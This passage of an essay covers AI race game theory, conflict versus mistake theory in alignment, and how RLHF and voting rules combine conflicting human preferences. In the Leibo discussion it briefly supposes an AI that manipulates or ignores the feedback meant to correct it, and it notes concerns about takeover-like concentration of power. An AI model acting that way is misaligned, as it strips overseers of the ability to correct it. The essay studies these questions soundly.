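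Against a careful rival, a developer does better by being careful when 0.9 − 0.45e is greater than 0.7 − 0.07e, that is, when e is below 0.2/0.38, or about 0.53. Against a rival who rushes, being careful is better when 0.7 − 0.63e is greater than 0.5 − 0.25e, which gives the same limit. So whatever the other does, each developer should be careful when e is below about 0.53 and rush when it is above that.

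At e = 1, both sides rush and get 0.25 each, although each would have got 0.45 if both had taken care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by rushing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had rushed.

The technology is the same and the precautions work equally well at every value of e. But when e rises above 0.53, the developers care enough about who wins to rush, and the chance of survival drops from 0.9 to 0.5. When e is between 0.53 and 1, they rush even though both still regard catastrophe as the worst outcome. A bystander who does not care which developer wins faces the same drop in the chance of a good outcome and has no choice to make.

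The result also depends on whether one developer's care helps when the other rushes. Suppose the chance of survival drops to 0.5 as soon as either rushes. Then, for any e strictly between 0 and 1, each developer does best by copying the other, so a believable promise to be careful could keep both careful. In the original game at high enmity, a developer who fully believed such a promise would still do better by rushing.

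### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses the same payoffs in a richer model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. When μ is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do. The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

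In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. Against this, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it is now likelier by ε to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/n. Gain and loss balance when:

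s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If enmity is halved, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

If every team instead knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up and e = 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by dropping to just under 0.2. It would prefer that nearly 20 per cent chance of success to losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore cuts its own level to 0.3, at which the runner-up could not overtake it even by abandoning every precaution.

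In a third case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take greater risks. With μ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
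| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity always lowers the risk, and the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. More teams usually raise the risk, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. When the importance of skill (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and all five are rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A merger would slow the race, but it would also leave fewer groups in control of the technology.

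The model assumes that full precautions always work, so a team can have a controllable AI if it is willing to go slowly enough. This means the model can explain why teams might neglect precautions they know about, but it doesn't address whether anyone can discover the right ones. A race could hinder that discovery too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would take time and resources from safety research and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

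### Later models and an experiment

In some later models, the risk of a shared disaster does not restrain the racers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the disaster harms both sides whoever causes it, so it cancels out when each side compares going first with going second. This resembles the second version of the two-developer game when the rival is already rushing, because one side's restraint then saves nobody.

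*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for very dangerous technology. In its model, two firms continuously choose their speed, from a complete pause to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium for both firms, and once they are level with safety research, no equilibrium of the kind studied has them hold back together permanently. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh, with the same design, in which a high hazard rules out perpetual racing. A shared interest in survival can therefore restrain rivals, provided the danger is great enough and they know it.

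*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also bears directly on the separation claim. Better technical safety research narrows the range of conditions under which firms race, but the racing equilibrium persists at any rate of safety progress below the firms' top speed.

Fudenberg and Koh found that firms have more trouble holding back when they can hide their capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities was safest. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong's older model choose only once, while firms that face each other for years need to see a rival's progress to know whether it is keeping its side of a bargain.

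Other writers doubt that racing is in anyone's interest. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that people may overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country and a laggard, each choosing between racing and a moratorium. The loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage and plays the same role as e. In this model, self-interest alone can favour a moratorium. In both papers, the outcome depends heavily on how much governments believe they would lose by coming second, which rivals may exaggerate to each other and to their own voters.

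There is little experimental evidence on this question. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has AI models play the same game, reports the payoffs. In each round, a safe player earns 1.0 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one. Unsafe development always earns more in the round but raises the player's risk of losing everything at the end.

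Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that the level of risk would affect this choice, but it made no clear difference, and neither did participants' general attitude to risk. The finding suggests that competitive pressure can outweigh a careful assessment of the risk. It does not test the argument from shared survival, because playing unsafely in this game can wipe out only the player's own winnings, not the rival's.

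### Rivals in August and September 2026

Real companies have not behaved quite as the bleakest models predict. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some work on its models in August 2026 after finding that its upcoming model Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, its rival Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI was thus willing to hold back some of its work alone, at least for a while, which a developer at e = 1 would never do. But a short pause sacrifices much less than giving up the race, and a company about to court investors may also want to look responsible.

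The next month, the heads of both companies joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that technical work inside individual laboratories would not be enough and that the laboratories needed shared standards for when to slow or stop. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), he also admits that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for managing the most serious risks, and he asks Congress for binding rules.

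A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would want a rule enforcing care, provided it bound the rival too. In the two-developer game at e = 1, enforced care raises each developer's payoff from 0.25 to 0.45, so self-interest is enough to explain why a developer would ask for the rule. It also raises the bystander's chance of a good outcome from 0.5 to 0.9. But if the companies wrote the standards among themselves, the bystander would still have no say in how much risk they allowed.

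## Whether disagreement comes from error or from opposed interests

The two developers in the racing game agree on every probability but still rush when enmity is high. Better information would not stop them, because neither has misjudged the odds. In most real disputes, the cause is harder to identify. People may disagree because some have the facts wrong or because they want incompatible things, and the remedy depends on the cause.

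### Alexander's contrast

Scott Alexander gave the two diagnoses popular names in *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a January 2018 post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. His "mistake theorists" treat politics as a kind of medicine, in which everyone is a doctor to the same patient, the state. They think people disagree because the case is difficult or because some of the doctors are bad, so they put their faith in experts and open debate. "Conflict theorists" treat politics as a war between blocs, typically a rich few and a poor many. On this view, a worker who wants a raise can debate it with the boss, but both know that they are on opposite sides and that the outcome depends mostly on their relative power. Conflict theorists therefore put their faith in unions, organisers and turnout.

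Alexander also distinguished easy and hard versions of each theory. An easy conflict theorist blames villains, while a hard one sees a clash between worldviews that each make sense to the people who hold them. He thought conflict theory was probably less helpful than mistake theory in general, though he had become less sure of this. Richard Ngo's *In defence of conflict theory* (2018) disputes that judgment.

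Alexander linked his contrast to sociology, and the EA Forum's *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory* traces it to the dispute between conflict theory and structural functionalism. But sociologists use conflict theory to explain how societies hold together and change, whereas Alexander mostly describes how people behave in political arguments. His conflict theorist will not politely explain why an opponent is wrong, though Marx and Dahrendorf wrote books doing that. A person can also accept Dahrendorf's account of authority and still prefer arbitration to a fight. Mistake theory differs from structural functionalism too, because Parsons explained social order by the values people share, while a mistake theorist may think a society is in chaos because its experts got the economics wrong.

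Alexander's readers raised further problems, and in a follow-up carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018), he called two of their challenges very appropriate. One was that public choice theory, the economic study of how politicians and officials behave, assumes conflict between special interests. The other was that Marxism began as a dry account of the incentives capitalists face. Another reader, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), pointed out that even Alexander's caricature of a conflict theorist thinks people fooled by a hired expert are mistaken and could be argued out of it. One side may therefore benefit from the other's error, so a single dispute can involve both error and opposed interests.

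### Three disputes over warehouse shifts

Suppose a company uses an AI to set shifts in a warehouse. The managers believe ten-hour shifts move more parcels per hour than eight-hour shifts. The workers believe tired people make enough errors in the last two hours to cancel the gain. A trial of both shift lengths could settle the disagreement, provided everyone trusts the count.

The workers also disagree among themselves about who should have Sundays off. Some want equal turns, some would put parents and churchgoers first, and some would favour the longest-serving. The AI could tell them everyone's family situation, religion and years of service without bringing them closer to agreement. A retired colleague with no shifts to lose might hold any of these views, which suggests that the workers differ in values as well as competing for free Sundays.

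On quiet nights the company needs only 30 people. If the AI cancels the other 20 shifts, worth £100 each, the company saves £2,000 that night and the workers lose £2,000. Nobody disputes the figures, and a manager may think the practice unkind, but the two sides have opposed interests. Better information can leave the workers worse off. If the AI learns to predict eight quiet nights a month instead of four, their monthly loss rises from £8,000 to £16,000.

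Information can sometimes reveal a deal that benefits both sides. If a worker would stay at home for £40 or more and a company would pay up to £100 to cancel the shift, both can gain from a price in between. But they can't use a forecast to decide what that price should be.

In practice these disputes overlap. The company keeps the parcel counts and injury records, so its interests can also distort the answer to the factual question. To show why mistake theorists value free debate, Alexander had imagined a hospital whose owner, a drug company, suppresses studies that hurt its sales. But one reader quoted by Slate Star Codex thought the example was as clear a case for conflict theory as anyone could imagine.

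### The axiom of rational convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) applied Alexander's contrast to AI alignment in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing … quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They argue that much alignment thinking rests on an often unstated assumption, which they call the axiom of rational convergence. The axiom is that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually arrive at one correct set of beliefs, values or plans.

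Leibo and colleagues compare rational convergence, the assumption that rational people would eventually agree, to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replace that axiom get a different geometry, such as that of a sphere, which is just as consistent. Leibo and colleagues suspect that researchers could likewise drop rational convergence and keep the rest of AI safety. They think the choice of axiom depends on the setting, and that in human societies some disputes persist however much education, information and time people have. One of their examples is whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, reward for effort or respect for rank.

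They class the axiom as mistake theory because it treats moral disagreement as noise that better reasoning would remove. Their main example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want after much more learning and reflection. They call their own alternative conflict theory, but without Alexander's war between rich and poor. They argue that people disagree because they have different interests, ways of life, histories and social positions, and that societies survive this through conventions, norms and institutions. For example, rival parties in a legislature follow the same procedures without adopting each other's values. People may comply because they think a procedure is legitimate, because the state would force them to, because they benefit, or out of habit.

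Leibo and colleagues propose that designers ask how people can live together instead of how to align AI with human values. In what they call the appropriateness framework, an AI should behave as its setting requires. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an AI that helps comedians and unacceptable from one that gives technical support. They argue that chatbots are bland because an AI that serves every setting has to be acceptable in the strictest one.

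They propose four design principles. Contextual grounding means telling the AI more about its setting and the people it deals with, so the warehouse's AI might know about school hours and local holidays. Community customisation lets each group shape the AI it uses, within the limits of the wider society, so one warehouse might share Sundays equally while another favours parents. Continual adaptation means the AI keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release. Polycentric governance spreads decisions over several overlapping authorities, from users and app developers to platforms and regulators.

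Leibo and colleagues admit that the first principle requires a lot of personal data, and they want strong privacy protection to go with it. An employer that knows which employees are religious or have young children could easily use this against them.

The framework suits the dispute about Sundays well because nobody has to prove which idea of fairness is correct, and the staff can vote on a rule and change it later. Leibo and colleagues also make the good point that most people will endorse preventing human extinction as a slogan, but any actual plan requires sacrifices. Countries may disagree about who should make them, wait for others to go first, or benefit from the added safety without contributing.

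### What coherent extrapolated volition needs

Yudkowsky's proposal does not assume full convergence. In the 2004 document, he thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to find. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example in which people, after reflection, still agree that they do not want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. The designers should conclude that they had defined the method badly only if it found no agreement anywhere.

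Yudkowsky also argued in 2008 that no argument could persuade every possible mind (summarised in MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] No Universally Compelling Arguments*). This is weaker evidence about human disagreement, because human minds are much more alike than possible minds in general and might still converge.

The proposal does rank the wishes people would have after reflection above the wishes they have now, and Leibo and colleagues are right to question this. Arbital argues that people with different moralities could agree in advance to let the extrapolation decide, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to let experiments decide. But both physicists believe that the electron has one mass, whereas according to Arbital, some moral disagreement will probably survive extrapolation. People therefore have to judge whether they would do better under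 the procedure than without it, and those who already have most of what they want may decline.

Leaving disagreements unresolved also favours whoever already has power, as it does under Korinek and Balwit's standard for social alignment. The company and its workers might never agree about cancelled shifts, however long they reflected, and the company would keep cancelling shifts.

When Leibo posted a version of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that coherent extrapolated volition means acting where human values cohere, not imposing coherence. Leibo replied that someone has to put the idea into practice and will measure coherence by the standards of their own culture, so the result would look just like imposition to people from another culture. This is a better argument than the one in the paper because it doesn't require anyone to believe in full convergence. But it also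 applies to the appropriateness framework, in which the company that provides the basic model keeps control of the fundamental safety rules. Somebody also has to decide which customs a community may build into its AI. Another reader thought some practices were atrocities, and would oppose a community that valued them rather than compromise with it.

A third reader guessed that most people worried about AI catastrophe are really conflict theorists, because they believe that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Leibo doubted that this belief favoured either theory. He holds that people's preferences come largely from the society around them. For example, someone who hears rock music at home and goes to concerts with friends comes to see themselves as someone who likes rock, and then chooses it. If moral preferences form the same way, what people would want after reflection depends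 partly on the society they reflect in.

Leibo called rational convergence a blind spot for the whole field, which is too sweeping. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a growing literature on contested values, including work that Sorensen and colleagues published in 2024, the year before Leibo's paper. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three targets, which *Position* (2026) explains. An AI might present the range of reasonable opinions, take on a particular outlook when asked, or give answers in the same proportions as the population does. These are alternatives to a single set of values, but they help less with the cancelled shifts, because an AI that describes both sides fairly still has to cancel a shift or keep it.

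### Facts and customs

Leibo and colleagues weaken the line between fact and opinion more than they need to. They write that what people call facts depends on norms about evidence, which are as culturally contingent as any other norms. They support this with research on traditional societies, whose members often rely on inherited techniques without understanding why they work.

The research does not show that causes themselves vary with culture. People can be ignorant of a cause, or have different standards for recognising one, even though the cause is the same. A cook may soak bitter cassava because her mother did, without knowing that soaking helps remove cyanide, but the cyanide is poisonous whatever her culture believes.

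The claim also undermines their own case. They call their assumption about disagreement "empirically justified", and they want researchers to study empirically whether humanity's views converge. But on their account, a reader whose culture had other rules of evidence could decline to be persuaded. Later in the paper, they say they still distinguish disputes that better information might resolve from those rooted in incompatible values, which restores most of the distinction they had removed.

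In the warehouse, the loss would fall mainly on the workers. If longer shifts cause more injuries, an accurate count is one of the few things they can use against a manager who denies it, while the company can get its way without winning the argument. Marxists need facts too, because their theory of ideology requires them to be able to call a ruling class's account of society false or misleading. Leibo and colleagues could give up the claim and lose almost nothing, because their case for managing conflict requires only that differences of values and interests persist.

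### Small differences and great power

If people's values remain different, some arguments about dangerous AI seem to apply to people too. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. Two sets of values may recommend the same things in everyday life but very different things when pursued to the limit. A powerful AI with nearly the right goals could therefore produce a nearly worthless future.

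A small calculation shows how this could happen between two people. Suppose there are 12 units of resources to spend on pleasure, p, or on contact with reality, r. Ann's value is p × r, so to her each is worthless without the other. Bill's value is simply p. If Ann controls everything, she spends 6 on each and gets 36. If Bill does, he spends all 12 on pleasure, and Ann gets 12 × 0 = 0. Both think pleasure is good, yet Bill's ideal world is worthless to her. But if Ann valued the sum, p + r, she would get 12 whoever was in charge. Different values therefore need not be disastrous, even when pursued to the extreme, because the outcome depends on how the values combine.

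Carlsmith gives similar examples. Yudkowsky had warned of futures in which people repeat a single perfect experience forever, or live among pleasant illusions inside machines, but Carlsmith has friends who would be content with them. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about many ordinary choices, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

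Perhaps reflection would bring such people together, but Yudkowsky has argued that it would not do the same for an AI. He says that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals, so reflection can settle on many different goals. Carlsmith asks why this would not also be true of humans. They share genes, brains and much of their upbringing, but nobody has shown that they are similar enough for reflection to lead them to the same goals. Selfish people pose a simpler problem, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

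Carlsmith thinks many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips, and he does not conclude that people are as dangerous to one another as a hostile AI. But his argument is a problem for anyone who insists that slightly wrong goals are ruinous. They must show that human values converge enough, accept that an all-powerful human would also be dangerous, or weaken their claim about AI.

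On this view, alignment is partly a question of the balance of power. If Bill controls only 6 of the 12 units and spends them on pleasure, Ann can spend her 6 on contact with reality and get 36 again. If Bill controls 9, she gets 27, and she gets nothing only if he controls all 12. Carlsmith adds that dividing power is not enough if people have none of it. If several AIs with different goals shared all 12 units and none cared about contact with reality, Ann would still get 0.

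One commenter replied that if adding powerful beings with different values always made a person worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. This is a good objection to the general claim, since newcomers also trade, invent and cooperate. It is weaker against Carlsmith's narrower worry about a world where beings indifferent to humans hold nearly all the power.

Leibo and colleagues also think the main danger is that one agent or close coalition gains overwhelming power, and they would rely on many centres of authority to prevent it. For an AI that can manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to correct it, they propose feedback mechanisms that grow stronger under such attacks, but they do not explain how to build them. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, agree that a universally moral AI is an ill-defined goal because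 human morality is plural. But they warn that very capable AI would remove the delays and frictions that have let societies with inconsistent values avoid collapse. If they are right, a court or legislature that managed disagreement well at human speed might be too slow.

### Consensus or contest

Political theorists have a similar dispute. Jürgen Habermas, an heir of the Frankfurt School, argued that a political decision is legitimate when the people it affects could accept it in a free and equal discussion where only the better argument counts. Chantal Mouffe, in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999), objected that this rationalist approach "erases the dimension of the political". In a 2000 version of the paper, she agreed with Habermas that democracy must do more than add up preferences, but thought he had misunderstood its main task.

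Jones (2014) explains in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project* that Mouffe thinks theorists of consensus refuse to recognise conflict as a basic feature of social life. In her view, power shapes even the terms of a discussion, and every settlement excludes somebody. Her alternative, agonistic pluralism, aims to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight to win but accept each other's right to fight.

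In the warehouse, a follower of Habermas would open the records to everyone, give workers and managers an equal chance to speak, and look for a rule on cancelled shifts that they could all accept. A follower of Mouffe would want the workers to keep their right to strike after the meeting, and would see any agreement as a truce that reflected each side's strength and that either side could reopen.

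Mouffe is more convincing about the cancelled shifts, since no argument can let both sides have the same £2,000. But Habermas accepted that people with opposed interests may have to bargain rather than agree, and asked that the bargaining be fair. Mouffe needs some consensus too, because adversaries have to accept certain rules, such as giving up violence. She then has to explain why those who reject the rules should submit to them, and it is hard to see how she can do that without the kind of arguments Habermas wanted.

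### What a Marxist would find missing

Leibo and colleagues cite Mouffe for the idea that societies can be stable despite lasting disagreement. She was at least as interested in who dominates whom. According to study notes on her 1999 article (GoConqr, *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?*), she warned that too much stress on difference can hide that some differences are relations of power.

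Leibo and colleagues picture society as a quilt of many communities, each with its own rules for members, and they include trade unions alongside religious groups. A Marxist would argue that a union exists because its members work for somebody else, and that the company and its workers have opposed interests, not just different customs. When the company cancels a shift, the money it saves is a wage that someone does not receive.

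This makes it unclear which community should customise the AI. If the warehouse counts as one community, the owner will probably speak for it, because the owner bought the AI and can dismiss people who object. If the workers count as a separate community, they can choose their own rule for Sundays, but they cannot stop the cancellations without taking money from the company.

Leibo and colleagues include coercion and the self-interest of powerful people among the things that hold societies together, and they hope for flourishing as well as peace. But they expect flourishing to follow from stability, and a warehouse may be stable because its workers are too weak to protest. Spreading authority among developers, platforms and regulators would not necessarily help, because all of them might leave the warehouse owner's power over wages unchanged.

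The Marxist would change who owns the warehouse. If the workers owned it together, they would still have to decide who works on Sundays, but they would keep the money saved by cancelling shifts on quiet nights. The dispute about cancelled shifts would then probably shrink to an argument over how to share the savings.

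## What happens when conflicting preferences are combined

The developer of a language model has to combine people's conflicting preferences, as a workplace does when deciding who works on Sundays, but with far more people. RLHF combines them mathematically. Depending on settings that engineers choose, the result can preserve a split in opinion or almost erase it.

### Sixty raters against forty

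Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question that divides the public, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. The formula that turns such choices into scores, given earlier, is the Bradley–Terry model. It can also be written as odds:

P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A) = e^(r(A) − r(B))

The raters' odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the best-fitting reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.405. This gap reproduces the raters' split exactly, so there is no error at this step.

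Engineers then train the language model to maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π stands for the probabilities that the trained model gives to each answer, and π₀ for those of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two differ and is zero when they are the same. The penalty weight β sets the cost of moving away from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the exact solution, which for two answers is:

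π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If the starting model finds A and B equally likely, the final odds are simply 1.5 to the power 1/β.

| Penalty weight β | Odds of A to B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |

At β = 1, the model keeps the raters' split. At β = 0.1, the odds of A rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the minority's answer nearly vanishes even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. With no penalty, the model would always give A, even if the raters had split 51 to 49. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for this near-total loss of a minority's answer.

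The starting model also affects the result. If it chose B nine times in ten, then at β = 1 the trained model would choose A only one time in seven, even though most raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues found that real starting models often favour one of two answers almost exclusively, perhaps partly because longer answers are less probable than short ones.

One proposal replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety, which makes the final proportions match the reward model's. Its simplest version made one small model write near-gibberish. A later version, which applies the reward only to answers that are fairly probable under the starting model, reduced the mismatch in proportions by 41 per cent in that model and by 29 per cent in a larger one.

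Giving answers in proportion to users' preferences is not obviously fairer than giving everyone the majority's answer. If users split 60:40 between answers A and B and each gets a random answer in those proportions, 52 per cent get the answer they prefer, compared with 60 per cent if everyone gets A. But the random method gives B's supporters their answer 40 per cent of the time instead of never. Asking each user which answer they want would please nearly everyone, but it works only when people can have different answers, so it cannot settle a shared decision such as who works on Sunday.

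### Strength of feeling

Because a reward model cannot tell divided raters from indifferent ones, it also misses how strongly people feel.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

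Suppose mentioning the grant annoys each of 80 students by 1 point and benefits each of the 20 poorer students by 50 points. Mentioning it produces a net gain of 920 points, but the students vote 80 to 20 against it. They would vote the same way if the poorer students gained only 2 points each. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to mention the grant or omit it, the odds against the trained model mentioning it are 4 to the tenth power, about a million to one.

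Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no fixed method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons of this kind alone, even with unlimited data. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much average benefit a population can lose. They measure the loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit a method delivers. They describe the single reward model as fitting a "mythical user".

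In their model, benefits range from 0 to 1, and a number k measures how reliably people choose what benefits them more. (They call it β, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight.) At k = 5, a person who gains a full point more from A than from B picks A 99.3 per cent of the time. Even then, if each person makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about 2.5. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this limit. When k is large, RLHF's worst-case distortion without a penalty is at least about twice that of Nash learning, and with a penalty it can grow exponentially with k. Typical losses may be much smaller, but the result means there is no general guarantee that RLHF serves the average user well.

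One remedy is to ask people how much they care. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks what they would pay to get one answer instead of another. But a rich student might pay $20 to skip a paragraph about grants, while a poor one could spare only $5 to read it. Giving everyone the same number of tokens to spend would remove this bias towards the rich, though people could still exaggerate.

### The voting rule inside RLHF

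Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified Borda count as the voting rule that RLHF implicitly uses. This rule scores each option by how often it wins against the others. The reward model ranks answers this way if raters differ in ways its inputs don't capture and they compare every pair of answers equally often.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF would favour red even though three of the five like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red 3 to 2.

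Borda's choice of red is defensible, because two people put blue last and nobody puts red last. But voters can change the result by lying. If blue's three supporters pretend to like red least, blue wins with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4. Raters who want to influence a model therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

In the three years since the Borda result, researchers have generalised it and looked for better rules. *Jackpot!* favours maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind Nash learning. In the example, this rule would choose blue. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a case in which Borda count fails to choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite but has the highest total value. Every method of learning from preferences implicitly contains some rule for collective decisions, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*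 (2026), so developers cannot avoid choosing one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues addressed this problem by giving each answer a range of possible scores, so that a wide range reveals hidden disagreement. They tested the method on data in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. A model that judged each answer by the low end of its range did so 13 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66 per cent compared with 68. Judging by the low end gives people who strongly dislike an answer something close to a veto, which makes more sense for bomb-making instructions than for information about grants.

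### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when voters rank three or more options, the only voting rules that meet several reasonable demands are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. The first demand is that the rule turn any set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent group ranking. The second is that if everyone prefers A to B, the group should too. The third is that the group's ranking of A against B should depend only on how people rank those two.

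Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda count puts C first. Instant run-off, which drops the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which gives priority to the largest majorities, puts B first. No option beats both of the others, because 12 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A.

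*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers use RLHF while treating every rater equally. This is misleading because all three rules treat the 23 voters equally. Arrow's theorem shows that each rule must fail some other demand, so somebody has to decide which one to give up. Theorists usually give up the demand that voters' opinions of C should not affect the choice between A and B, which Borda count violates.

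The 40 raters' answer vanished because β was low. Arrow's theorem cannot explain this, since it does not apply when there are only two options. The theorem also assumes that a voting rule uses only rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, which links this view to neoclassical economics, Arrow thought comparisons of different people's utility had no meaning. Anyone who thinks a grant matters more to a poor student than a shorter page does to a rich one rejects that view.

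### Pluralistic alignment

Developers can also try to keep more than one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls the three targets described earlier Overton pluralism (explaining both A and B), steerable pluralism (giving B on request) and distributional pluralism (giving A 60 times in 100). Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable.

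Each target has its own difficulty. If a model presents a range of reasonable opinions, somebody must decide which ones qualify, and a careless list can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. A model that takes on a group's outlook may reduce the group to a stereotype, and one that copies a population's opinions will also copy the harmful ones.

Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that alignment training makes models less representative. They gave models opinion surveys and measured the distance between the models' answers and those of people in several countries, with zero meaning that the answers had the same proportions. For Google's Gemma model, training increased the distance from Americans' answers from 0.36 to 0.52 and from Japanese people's answers from 0.33 to 0.51. The distance also increased in almost every other comparison.

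Newer methods train for variety directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a model for covering the perspectives on a reference list and for not repeating itself. A second model matches each perspective to at most one item on the list, so that two versions of the same point do not count twice. Training raised a small model's average coverage score from 16.6 to 46.7, whereas telling it to give several perspectives raised the score to 27.2. The trained model, with 3 billion parameters, beat one with 20 billion by 37.4 per cent and an earlier system that combined several models by 19.1 per cent.

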